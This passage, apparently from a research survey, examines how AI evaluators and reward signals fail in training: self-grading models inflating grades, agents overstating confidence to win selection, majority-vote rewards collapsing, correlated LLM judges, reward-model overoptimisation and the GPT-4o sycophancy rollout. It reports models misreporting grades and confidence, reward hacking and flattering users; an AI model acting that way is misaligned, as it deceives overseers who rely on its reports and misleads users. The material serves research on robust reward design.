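On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade version rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the Control version, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summaries, it was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade version and 0.55 in the Honest version, so consequences added about 0.37. Some of the 0.55 may come from the scoring method. A good summary worded differently from the reference overlaps little with it, so even a fair grader would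 look overconfident. On film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 in the Selfgrade version and close to zero or negative in the Honest version, so nearly all of it came from the consequences.

When every grade is full marks, inflation equals one minus accuracy, so it is small wherever the model does the task well. Mistral, for example, kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. The gap between 0.92 and 0.20 therefore doesn't show that the model graded film reviews more honestly. Africa and Ting suggest that the gap also arises because a guaranteed reward is more attractive on ambiguous tasks, where the model expects a low score.

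The Honest version removes the incentive to inflate grades but doesn't train the model to grade accurately. Its updates also cover the grade, but the reward depends only on the answer, so an accurate grade gets no more reward than a wrong one. The experiment was small, with two models, 500 rounds of training and 100 examples per task.

Grades can become inflated even when no training update passes through them. In *RecurSE*, the auditing copy shares the model's weights, so when both answered YES or NO, training the model to say YES more often made the copy do the same. The reward rose, but the model's judgments did not become more accurate. Having the copy give a score from 0 to 4 instead largely fixed the problem, and a 9-billion-parameter model then gained 12.9 points on a set of human-checked judgments. The copy's scores still became less accurate late in training, so the team used the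 human-checked set to decide when to stop.

### Agents competing to be selected

Consequences can also change a model's report without any training. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, had six AI agents search for documents that would answer a question. A coordinator then used the work of the two agents that reported the most confidence. The researchers fixed each agent's documents, evidence and initial confidence, then asked for a final confidence under three different payoffs. They used 200 questions, so each payoff produced 1,200 reports:

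| Payoff described to the agent | Average change in confidence | Agents below the cutoff that moved above it |
|---|---|---|
| None | baseline | 0% |
| Benefit from being selected | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| Benefit from being selected, plus a score for accuracy | +0.070 | 51.6% |

The evidence was the same in every condition, so the change came from the payoff. This is misreporting, but the agents received no actual reward or training update, so they may have treated the payoff as an instruction to play a competitive role. The experiment shows that current models will overstate their confidence when a prompt gives them a reason to, but not that they would do so unprompted or that training would strengthen the habit.

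Describing an incentive to a model can change its stated confidence much more easily than the quality of its work. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, ran two models on 60 tasks with checkable results and found that motivating language in the prompt had no detectable effect on their success rate.

The accuracy score in the table is the Brier score, $1-(r-y)^2$, where $r$ is the reported probability and $y$ is 1 if the agent's contribution turns out to be useful and 0 otherwise. When nothing else is at stake, an agent maximises its expected score by reporting its true belief, and overstating by $d$ costs $d^2$ on average. Selection adds a fixed benefit $b$ as soon as the report passes the cutoff. If the accuracy score has weight $\eta$, overstating pays whenever

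$$b > \eta d^2$$

With a benefit of 0.04 and a weight of 1, any agent within 0.2 of the cutoff gains by overstating. Quadrupling the weight halves that distance. An agent close enough to the cutoff still gains, however large the weight.

Zhou and colleagues therefore designed a rule that they call audited pivot scoring. It has four parts:

1. The coordinator subtracts the benefit of being selected from the agent's payoff.
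2. It audits a random share of all contributions, including those it did not select. If an audited contribution was selected and proves useful, the agent earns the value of its place. Dividing these credits by the audit rate keeps the average payoff the same as with a full audit.
3. It charges each selected agent for the value that the others lose because that agent took a place.
4. It adds the Brier score for audited contributions.

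Suppose three agents compete for two places worth 1 each, and they believe their contributions will be useful with probabilities 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. If the third agent reports 0.7, it displaces the second and is charged 0.6. Its expected credit is only 0.5, so it loses 0.1, plus another 0.04 on the accuracy score. Zhou and colleagues prove that under these rules, an agent's only best choice is to report its true belief, whatever the other agents report.

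They also tested a simpler rule that leaves out the credit and the charge in steps 2 and 3. It is truthful in theory too, because once the benefit of selection is gone, only the accuracy score matters. For these tests, the agents had a tool that listed the expected payoff of each possible report without marking the best one:

| Rule | Average distance from initial confidence | Agents moving above the cutoff | Same selection as with initial confidence |
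|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score alone | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Simpler rule | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Audited pivot scoring | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Both rules removed nearly all the misreporting, and the simpler one led to the right selection more often. The extra charge helps more when payoffs are uncertain. In a simulation with noisy payoff estimates, reports that changed the selection fell from 18.6% under the simpler rule to 11.2% under audited pivot scoring.

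The tool probably accounts for much of this success, because an agent that reads the table only has to pick the row with the highest payoff. Zhou and colleagues did not report how agents without the tool respond to either rule. With the accuracy score alone, more agents moved above the cutoff with the tool (75.3%) than without it (51.6%), perhaps because they could see in the table that overstating raised their payoff.

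Both rules also require the coordinator to know how much selection is worth to each agent. When its estimate was off by 5%, audited pivot scoring led to the right selection only 46.5% of the time, and the simpler rule did so about 15% of the time. Auditing one contribution in ten, instead of all of them, made payoffs in the search task about 15 times as variable.

The rules recover what an agent believes, but that belief can be wrong. The agents' initial confidence had an average squared error of 0.414, while always reporting 50% would have given 0.25. The agents made this error before selection was at stake, so no reward for honest reporting would remove it. Having them discuss and revise their estimates reduced the error to 0.198.

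### Rewards from a model's own majority answer

A model can also grade itself by answering the same question several times and giving a reward of 1 to each answer that matches the most common one. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) show in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that this reward makes the model more certain of whatever it already prefers. Under the KL formula, with a penalty of weight $\lambda$ measured from the current model, a full round of training would multiply the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\lambda}$.

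With $\lambda = 1$, an answer that starts at 40% would reach 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real updates move in the same direction but go only part of the way each time. The penalty slows this growth but doesn't stop it, because the comparison model is replaced each round. The formula doesn't depend on whether the majority answer is correct.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 17,000 maths problems with this reward. At first, this worked as well as training with the true answers, or better. Later, the majority reward kept rising while accuracy on held-out problems fell. They varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of answers per question, and nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. The most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps.

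According to Gupta and Joshi, the share of correct rewards in one such run fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. A reward is correct if it matches the one the true answer key would have given. This share can start high even when the majority answer is often wrong. In a study they cite, only 37% of majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of rewards were, because most wrong answers didn't match the wrong majority and rightly earned nothing. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly eight times, and only two of the answers agree. Those two earn a false reward, and the other six are correctly rejected. Once training has made the model give the agreed answer all eight times, all eight rewards are false.

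Here the trained-in bias is the model's initial preferences, and attaching consequences to the grades amplifies it. Each answer is also a vote on which answers earn the reward, so training favours agreement whether or not the agreed answer is right. Average accuracy can hide the damage. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which accuracy stayed level or rose while the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained the ability to solve only 0.7%.

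The harm depends on the amount of training data. He and colleagues saw no collapse in 600 steps with 128 problems or fewer, but always saw it with 512 or more. Even when they chose 32 problems on which the majority was almost always wrong, the model improved on held-out maths competitions. Training on so few problems barely changed the model's general behaviour, and He and colleagues think it mostly memorised those answers.

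A limited amount of outside checking prevents much of the loss on larger datasets. Gupta and Joshi describe three approaches:

- One team rewarded the majority answer only after a proof assistant had confirmed it. Average scores across nine benchmarks were close to those from training with true answers (35.40 against 35.56 in one comparison).
- Another bought correct answers for 20% of the problems. This prevented collapse when the team chose which problems to check, but not when it picked them at random.
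- A third gave more weight to votes that a checking tool supported. Only 25% to 39% of the tool's approvals were correct, but the trained models beat plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons. Discarding the votes that the tool rejected made results worse.

A model can sometimes check its own solutions during training, if checking is much easier than solving. He et al. trained Qwen3 models on a puzzle about reaching a target number with simple arithmetic, using the model's own verdict on each solution as the reward. The share of correct rewards dropped around step 200, then recovered and settled above 0.5, and the models kept improving. But the untuned 1.7-billion-parameter model learned with only one of two checking prompts, while its instruction-tuned version learned with both.

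### Judges related to the model they grade

An AI judge may favour answers from its own model or a related one. Ranking them higher doesn't show bias by itself, because those answers may be better, so a researcher needs an independent measure of quality, such as human labels or an answer key. To show that the judge misreports, the researcher would also have to change what depends on its grades. If the preference stayed the same, it would be a trained-in bias.

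A judge from the same model family as the trained model can do harm even if it doesn't prefer that family's writing. If it shares the trained model's blind spots, it will tend to accept the mistakes that model makes most often. J can then be negative on the prompts where those mistakes occur, as it can with an answer key that matches the model's usual mistake, even if the judge is accurate on average.

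*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often judges make the same mistakes, but not whether they prefer their own models' answers. The nine judges came from seven companies and included two models from OpenAI and two from Meta. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators.

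Errors correlated at 0.437 and 0.435 for the two pairs of judges from the same company, compared with an average of 0.389 for judges from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.603, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the judges chose the better of two answers, the extra correlation within companies was larger, at 0.109. These differences are rough estimates because there were only two same-company pairs, but they suggest that choosing a judge from a different company gives limited protection against shared mistakes.

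These verdicts had no consequences, so the errors come from training. When comparing two answers, all nine judges also favored whichever appeared first, even though the prompt included an instruction not to.

### Why more judges help so little

If the judges' errors were independent, a majority vote would correct most of them. Suppose each judge passes 30% of bad answers and fails 30% of good ones, for a J of 0.4. A majority of three independent judges has a J of 0.57, and a majority of nine has 0.80. Kohli used a formula from survey statistics to estimate how many independent votes a panel is really worth. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$,

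$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

The average correlation in the sentence task was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. Five judges were worth 1.96, and adding more with the same correlation could never bring the total to 2.6. Ten human labels per item were worth 5.8 votes.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli simulated judges with the same individual error rates but independent mistakes, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. Item difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their mistakes were independent. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, so a developer who trains only on answers that every judge approves would still reward some bad ones.

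The result was similar on two other sets of language questions and on pairs of answers, where nine judges were worth between 1.99 and 2.48 votes. Changing the wording or the temperature made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's worth to 1.94 votes. The best single judge beat the panel on three of the four datasets, but a developer would need correct labels to know which judge was best.

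When a panel of judges grades a model in training, the errors that judges share matter more than the number of votes. Voting averages out independent errors but keeps the mistakes that most judges make, and the model can learn to trigger those mistakes across the panel.

Researchers disagree about how much it helps to combine votes in better ways. Kohli weighted judges by their accuracy and also tried a standard method that estimates each judge's error rates without correct labels. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. A method that also used the correlations between judges closed 20.6% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority vote on another.

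*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* gives a more optimistic theoretical result. If judges' patterns of agreement differ when they are wrong and when they are right, a rule that accounts for this difference makes fewer and fewer errors as judges are added. A rule that assumes independence can keep making the same share of errors because it treats shared errors as strong evidence. *From Many Voices to One* tries to separate true quality from features that sway several judges, such as length. Gupta and Joshi report that it beat majority voting on most benchmarks, but neither that method nor Kohli's alternatives have been tested in reinforcement learning.

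Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky show in *RoPoLL* that one corrupted judge can move a panel's ordinary average by an unlimited amount, though in practice the range of the scoring scale limits the shift. They propose a more robust way to combine scores. Such methods work when most judges are sound, so they offer little protection against a mistake that most of the panel shares.

Kohli estimates that halving the average correlation between judges, from 0.39 to 0.20, would make nine judges worth 3.5 independent votes. At the present correlation, no number of judges could reach that total. Adding an evaluator that works differently, such as a proof assistant or a human rater, may therefore help more than adding several language models.

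## When should reward depend only weakly on the evaluator's report?

A developer who can't remove an evaluator's errors can still choose how strongly the evaluator's reports affect training. Economists have long studied the equivalent question of how much of a worker's pay should depend on measured performance. Their best-known answer relies on the worker's dislike of risk, which a trained model doesn't have. A more recent argument, about measurements that become less accurate when more depends on them, applies much better.

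### Pay, luck and risk

Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, derives the classic formula from a model he developed with Paul Milgrom. A worker chooses an effort $e$, and the employer sees only the result $x = e + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is luck or measurement error with variance $\sigma^2$. The worker earns a fixed wage plus a share $\alpha$ of $x$.

A larger share $\alpha$ motivates more effort, because the worker keeps increasing effort until the extra pay no longer outweighs the extra work. It also makes pay depend more on luck, with a variance of $\alpha^2\sigma^2$. A worker with risk aversion $r$ dislikes this risk as much as losing $\tfrac12 r\alpha^2\sigma^2$ in wages, so the employer must pay that much more to keep the worker.

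Now suppose the employer raises the share slightly. Effort rises by $1/c''$ for each unit of extra share, where $c''$ is the rate at which further effort gets more costly. Each extra unit of effort produces 1 and costs the worker $\alpha$, so the gain is $(1-\alpha)/c''$. The extra cost of risk is $r\alpha\sigma^2$. The two are equal at the best share:

$$\alpha^* = \frac{1}{1 + r\,c''\,\sigma^2}$$

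With $r = 2$, $c'' = 0.5$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the worker should keep half of the result. If the noise variance rises to 9, the share falls to a tenth.

In this formula, noise affects the best share only because it is multiplied by the worker's risk aversion, $r$. If $r$ is zero, the best share is 1 however noisy the measurement is. Holmström describes this arrangement as renting the business to the worker, who pays a fixed fee and keeps everything the business earns.

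Nothing in training corresponds to $r$, because the developer doesn't have to compensate a model for an unlucky reward. Without a KL penalty, random errors mainly slow training as long as J is positive, as Rad and colleagues showed. With a penalty of weight $\lambda$, random errors are a reason to strengthen the incentive, because the final accuracy depends on $J/\lambda$. A developer whose evaluator has a J of 0.5 must halve $\lambda$ to reach the accuracy that a perfect evaluator would give.

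Random error is therefore a weak reason to use weak rewards, but it is still a reason, because some models in the experiments with injected errors collapsed at a positive J. A developer can also reduce the effect of noise by sampling more answers per prompt or taking smaller steps, without making the model learn less from the evaluator in the end.

Holmström also gives a reason for weak incentives that doesn't depend on luck. Suppose the measurement is $x = e_1 + e_2$, where $e_1$ is real work and $e_2$ is manipulation that the employer doesn't value. If each costs the worker half its square, a worker paid a share $\alpha$ of $x$ does $\alpha$ units of both. The total benefit after the worker's costs is $\alpha - \alpha^2$, which is largest at a share of one half and zero at a share of 1, even though the measurement contains no noise. Holmström's real example is the American bank Wells Fargo,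 where managers under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts without their customers' knowledge.

In that model, the loss is the worker's wasted effort, which the employer has to pay for. Wasted effort matters much less in AI training, where manipulation does a different kind of damage by making the report a worse guide to which answers are good.

### A report that gets worse the more it counts

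Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analyse this damage. They study a designer who has to make decisions from data that people can manipulate, such as a search engine that ranks websites by signals their owners can inflate. Each website has a true quality $q$ and a gaming ability $g$. The designer sees the report

$$x = q + m\,b\,g$$

where $b$ is the weight the designer gives to the report and $m$ is how easy manipulation is. The designer's decision is $b\,x$ plus a constant, and the loss is the average squared difference between the decision and $q$.

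Suppose that quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated, that each has a variance of 1, and that $m = 1$. The designer chooses the constant so that decisions are right on average. Measuring $q$ and $g$ from their averages, the decision then misses true quality by

$$b\,(q + b\,g) - q = -(1-b)\,q + b^2 g$$

The two parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the loss:

$$L(b) = (1-b)^2 + b^4$$

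The first term is the loss from ignoring good information. The second is the loss from manipulation, which grows very quickly with the weight $b$ because a larger $b$ makes owners inflate the report more and also multiplies the inflated part.

Frankel and Kartik also split the loss in another way, into what the report no longer reveals about quality and what the designer loses by not using the report as well as possible:

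| Weight $b$ | Weight that would fit the resulting data best | Loss from manipulated data | Loss from using the data badly | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5898 | 0.742 | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
| 0.6823 | 0.6823 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The designer loses as much with a weight of 0 on the report as with a weight of 1. At 0, nobody has a reason to manipulate the report, so it reveals quality perfectly, but the designer ignores it. At 1, the designer treats a heavily manipulated report as accurate.

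A designer who repeatedly refits the rule to new data ends up with the weight of 0.68. Starting from a weight of 1, a regression on the manipulated data gives 0.5. Owners then manipulate less, so the next regression gives 0.8, and the ones after that give 0.61 and 0.73. At 0.68, the weight best fits the data it produces, so refitting no longer changes it.

A weight of 0.59 still gives a 9% lower loss than 0.68. At 0.68 the designer is already using the data as well as possible, so a slightly different weight adds almost nothing to the loss from using the data badly, while any reduction makes the data more accurate. Lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.67 adds about 0.0004 to that loss and cuts the loss from manipulation by about 0.006.

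The designer has to commit to the weight of 0.59. At that weight, manipulation falls and the report becomes more accurate, so a new regression gives 0.74. A designer who resets the weight to match each new regression will soon be back at 0.68.

How far to hold back depends on how easy the report is to manipulate. With $m = 0.5$ the best weight is 0.77, and with $m = 2$ it is 0.42. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is always positive and always lower than a positive weight that re-fitting settles on, but the proof needs several assumptions:

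- Gaming ability differs between agents. If everyone inflated the report equally, the designer could subtract the inflation, as an employer can subtract leniency that all supervisors share.
- The designer cares about quality and not about gaming ability. In the example above, the result reverses if gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the designer wants to measure.
- The designer can commit to a rule and is important enough to change people's behaviour. When many banks use the same credit scores, none of them can reduce manipulation alone, so each does best by using the re-fitted weight.
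- The decision is a straight-line function of the report, and so is the manipulation.

### What carries over to training

For a trained model, the counterparts of $b$ are the settings that decide how far the report moves the model: the KL penalty, the number of steps, the number of candidates and the report's share of the total reward. The size of the reward isn't one of them, because GRPO cancels it. Gaming ability corresponds to how much approval an answer can gain without being better, for instance by adding padding or a trigger phrase. This gain differs between answers. If it were the same for all of them, the group average would cancel it.

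Frankel and Kartik's designer wants an accurate decision about a quality that never changes, while a developer wants training to raise quality. They note that a designer who also wants better performance will choose a larger weight, and that this can reverse their result. The figure of 0.59 therefore doesn't apply to a training run. An evaluator's accuracy still depends on how hard training pushes against it, so a developer who relies on accuracy measured before training will set too strong an incentive.

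A developer who keeps retraining a reward model on the latest outputs is in a similar position to the designer who keeps re-fitting. Each new reward model may be accurate on the outputs it was trained on, but optimising against it as hard as that accuracy seems to justify will again produce outputs that it scores less accurately.

### True quality rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. The large model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and tracked how the gold reward changed.

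They used two kinds of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. They measured how far each had moved from the starting model by $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence is about $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or 1.8 for 16 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000. The gold reward followed these curves:

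$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how much the optimisation helps at first and $\beta$ how quickly the benefit wears off. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, a divergence of 4, which takes about 150 candidates. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 candidates, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000.

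Larger reward models and more training data gave higher gold rewards. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. When the model being trained was larger, it gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more. Gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

Gao and colleagues also show why random error can't explain the fall. Suppose a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both have a normal distribution with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point better than average. The score overstates how good the answer is, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. They attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the reward model saw in training. If longer answers were better in the training data, the reward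 model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

The earlier example of a flaw that appears in 1% of answers and always gets the top score produces the same shape. Suppose that the flaw makes an answer's quality −2. The quality of the other answers follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the evaluator ranks them perfectly:

| Candidates | Chance that the pick has the flaw | Average quality of the pick |
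|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.02 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.91 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.21 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.28 |
| 256 | 92% | −1.63 |

The evaluator's own score rises in every row.

Training against AI judges that use rubrics produces the same curve. In *Rubric Dropout*, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on medical rubrics got its best score from a stronger judge, 31.2%, at about step 240. By step 600 that score had fallen, while the training judge's score had risen to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

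### Choosing the number of candidates

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied methods that pick among a model's answers without retraining it. They prove that as optimisation gets stronger, true quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. They call the point where it starts to fall the hacking threshold. If quality can change direction only once, a developer can increase the number of candidates until quality drops and be sure that no larger number would do better.

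As stated, the theorem applies to any true reward, which is too broad. Suppose the only good answers are those whose scores lie between the 70th and 75th percentiles or between the 99th and 99.5th. The chance that the highest-scoring candidate is good is 5.5% with one candidate, 9.4% with 3, 7.5% with 10 and 24% with 100, so quality rises, falls and then rises again. The theorem holds when quality changes direction at most once as the score increases, as it would if scores were a good guide up to some level and a bad one above it.

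Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, needs a set of answers with both proxy and true scores to find the threshold. It can adjust either the number of candidates or how strongly selection favors high proxy scores. The second option uses soft best-of-n, which chooses answer $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r_i}$, where $r_i$ is the answer's proxy score. With a very large $\lambda$, it almost always chooses the top-scoring answer, and with $\lambda = 0$, it chooses at random. In their experiments, this hedging avoided the fall and did better than ordinary best-of-n.

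Soft selection helped less in a test on robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes models that turn camera images and instructions into movements, with a verifier that picks among up to 75 candidate actions. With more candidates, the verifier increasingly picked actions it had overrated. Soft selection, tested at four levels on 60 cases, brought only a modest improvement, and no single level was best for both safety and task success under every type of verifier error.

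Another option is to trust scores less when an answer looks unusual. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a small predictor to imitate the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When the predictor does this badly, the answer is probably unlike those the reward model was trained on, so the method subtracts a penalty from its score. As the number of candidates grew, the performance of ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell, while this version kept improving. The penalty targets the errors that cause the fall and leaves the incentive strong elsewhere. It can't catch an answer that looks typical but still gets too high a score from the reward model.

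### How much optimisation the data can support

The developer may not have true scores, but does know how many human comparisons went into the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given number supports. In their model, the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The developer has $M$ comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to any one prompt. The trained model may diverge from the starting model by at most $K$. Whatever method the developer uses, the gain in quality is at most

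$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Best-of-$n$ gives an intuition for this. The best of $n$ answers is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ better than average, and choosing it takes a divergence of about $\log n$. But the comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. Searching among more than about $2pM$ answers can't help, because the developer knows nothing about the rest.

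The best divergence $K$ is therefore about $\log(pM)$. With ten times as many comparisons, a developer can raise $K$ by 2.3 or use ten times as many candidates. The gain grows very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons and measured the best gold reward that each could achieve. The square-root formula explained between 95% and 99% of the variation. It fitted much better than growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but only slightly better than $\log M$. In the two noisy tests with the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted marginally better. The curve kept the same shape when 33.6% of the labels were made wrong.

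The theory doesn't predict the fall in quality because it assumes a reward model that scores each answer by its expected quality given the comparisons. Optimising harder against such scores can never lower average quality, so exceeding the budget would bring no further gain but do no harm. It does harm in practice because real reward models give high scores to answers the comparisons provide no information about. The formula therefore indicates the scale of a sensible budget, but a developer still has to look for the peak.

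### Deciding when to stop

In reinforcement learning, the developer can look for the peak in quality by measuring quality during training. *Critical-State RL* (2026) gives a simple example in which the training score is $1 - e^{-\theta}$ and true quality is lower by $0.15\,\theta$, where $\theta$ grows with training. Quality peaks at 0.565 around step 10 and falls to 0.449 by step 60, while the training score keeps rising. Stopping when measured quality stopped improving gave an average quality of 0.560. Stopping when the training score stopped improving took about twice as long and gave 0.547.

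The two rules are close here because the training score flattens soon after quality peaks, and real runs may not be so convenient. *EvalStop* (2026) compares stopping rules for RLHF jobs that share a computing platform, some of them healthy and some hacking their reward:

| Stopping rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Stop every job at a fixed point | 64.5% of healthy jobs stopped too |
| Stop when the training loss flattens | 38.3% of hacking jobs caught, 24.7% of healthy jobs stopped |
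| Stop when outside evaluations get worse | 1.5% of healthy jobs stopped, and 98.3% of stopped jobs were hacking |

The loss flattened at similar points in healthy and hacking jobs, so it couldn't be used to tell them apart. Judged only on computing time, a fixed stopping point looked best because it ended every job early. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) also warns that early stopping can leave image generators under-trained.

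A developer could instead try to make the fall less steep. The method in *Rubric Dropout* removes a random 30% to 50% of the rubric criteria at each step, using the same selection for every answer to a prompt. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the reward only some of the time. For the 8-billion-parameter model, dropping half of the criteria raised the average score from the stronger judge over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions.

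However, the model trained without dropout had already reached 31.2% and 67.5% at its peaks, and dropout hardly changed the peaks. Stopping training at the peak would therefore have helped more than dropout, especially in science. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of stopping, because it picks the best of many noisy measurements after the fact. Dropout is most useful to a developer who can't afford to look for the peak. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the training judge, but the developer needs it only for occasional checks.

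### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty limits optimisation throughout training, without anyone having to choose a stopping point. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) shows that, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty of weight $\lambda$, no answer can become more than $e^{1/\lambda}$ times as likely as it was in the starting model if training reaches its optimum. Best-of-n has a similar limit of $n$ times.

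With $\lambda = 0.25$, the limit is a factor of 55, so a flaw that starts in one answer in 10,000 can spread to at most 0.55% of answers. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the factor is 22,000, and the same flaw could appear in every answer. The protection therefore depends on how rare the flaw is at the start, and a weak penalty gives practically no protection.

A strong penalty also holds back real improvement, as *GRPO-Guard* notes. Gao and colleagues found no setting that avoided this trade-off. In their runs, gold reward depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, so the penalty worked like early stopping. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

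Later work suggests that the route to the final model can matter too. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares keeping the penalty fixed, reducing it in stages, and keeping its weight fixed while regularly replacing the reference model with the latest trained model. If each stage runs to its optimum, the last two methods lead to the same model. In the experiments, replacing the reference worked best, followed by reducing the penalty. The suggested reason is that a recent reference keeps the model near good answers it has already found, while a weak penalty lets it move anywhere. Each replacement also resets the limit on rare flaws. With $\lambda = 0.25$, four stages allow a flaw to become about 9 million times as common.

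The penalty for departing from the starting model can fail completely when the evaluator's errors are sometimes enormous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, which describes how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. With a light tail, large errors are so rare that weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit. Some policies can earn an arbitrarily high reward when the tail is heavy, while being no better than the starting model.

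The difference comes from the size of the KL penalty. Suppose a policy gives an answer whose score is 1,000 too high once in every 1,000 answers, which raises its average reward by 1. The KL divergence from the starting model is roughly the share of such answers times the logarithm of how much more common they have become. If the errors have a heavy tail, one in a billion of the starting model's answers might have such an error. The policy makes these answers a million times as common, so the divergence is about 0.001 × ln(1,000,000), or 0.014. If the errors have a light tail, the starting probability might be $e^{-1000}$, and the divergence is about 0.99.

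When errors are heavy-tailed, exploiting larger ones makes the KL penalty even smaller. If the chance of an error falls with the cube of its size, an error of a million appears once in $10^{18}$ of the starting model's answers. A policy that produces it once in a million answers gets the same increase in average reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.00003. Users see no improvement because almost all the policy's answers are still those of the starting model.

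Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found errors consistent with a light tail, which is reassuring for those models. But they point out that heavy tails are common in real-world data and could appear in future sources of reward. A reward between 0 and 1 can't have a heavy tail, so for pass-or-fail verifiers and rubric scores the danger is that the penalty is too weak for the flaws in question.

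### Too much weight on user feedback

In April 2025, OpenAI released a model that had relied too heavily on one biased signal in training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

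OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the GPT-4o update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first public statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

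The users presumably liked the answers they approved, so they weren't misreporting, but their approval was a biased measure of what OpenAI wanted to reward. Giving approval a little weight can teach the model to avoid bad answers. Giving it more weight also rewards agreement, and as the model learns to agree more, approval becomes a poorer guide to whether an answer is good. This is the mechanism in Frankel and Kartik's model, and here the manipulation is agreeableness.

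OpenAI didn't publish the weights of its reward signals or the separate effect of each change. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI thinks each change may have contributed, so the case doesn't show how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused.

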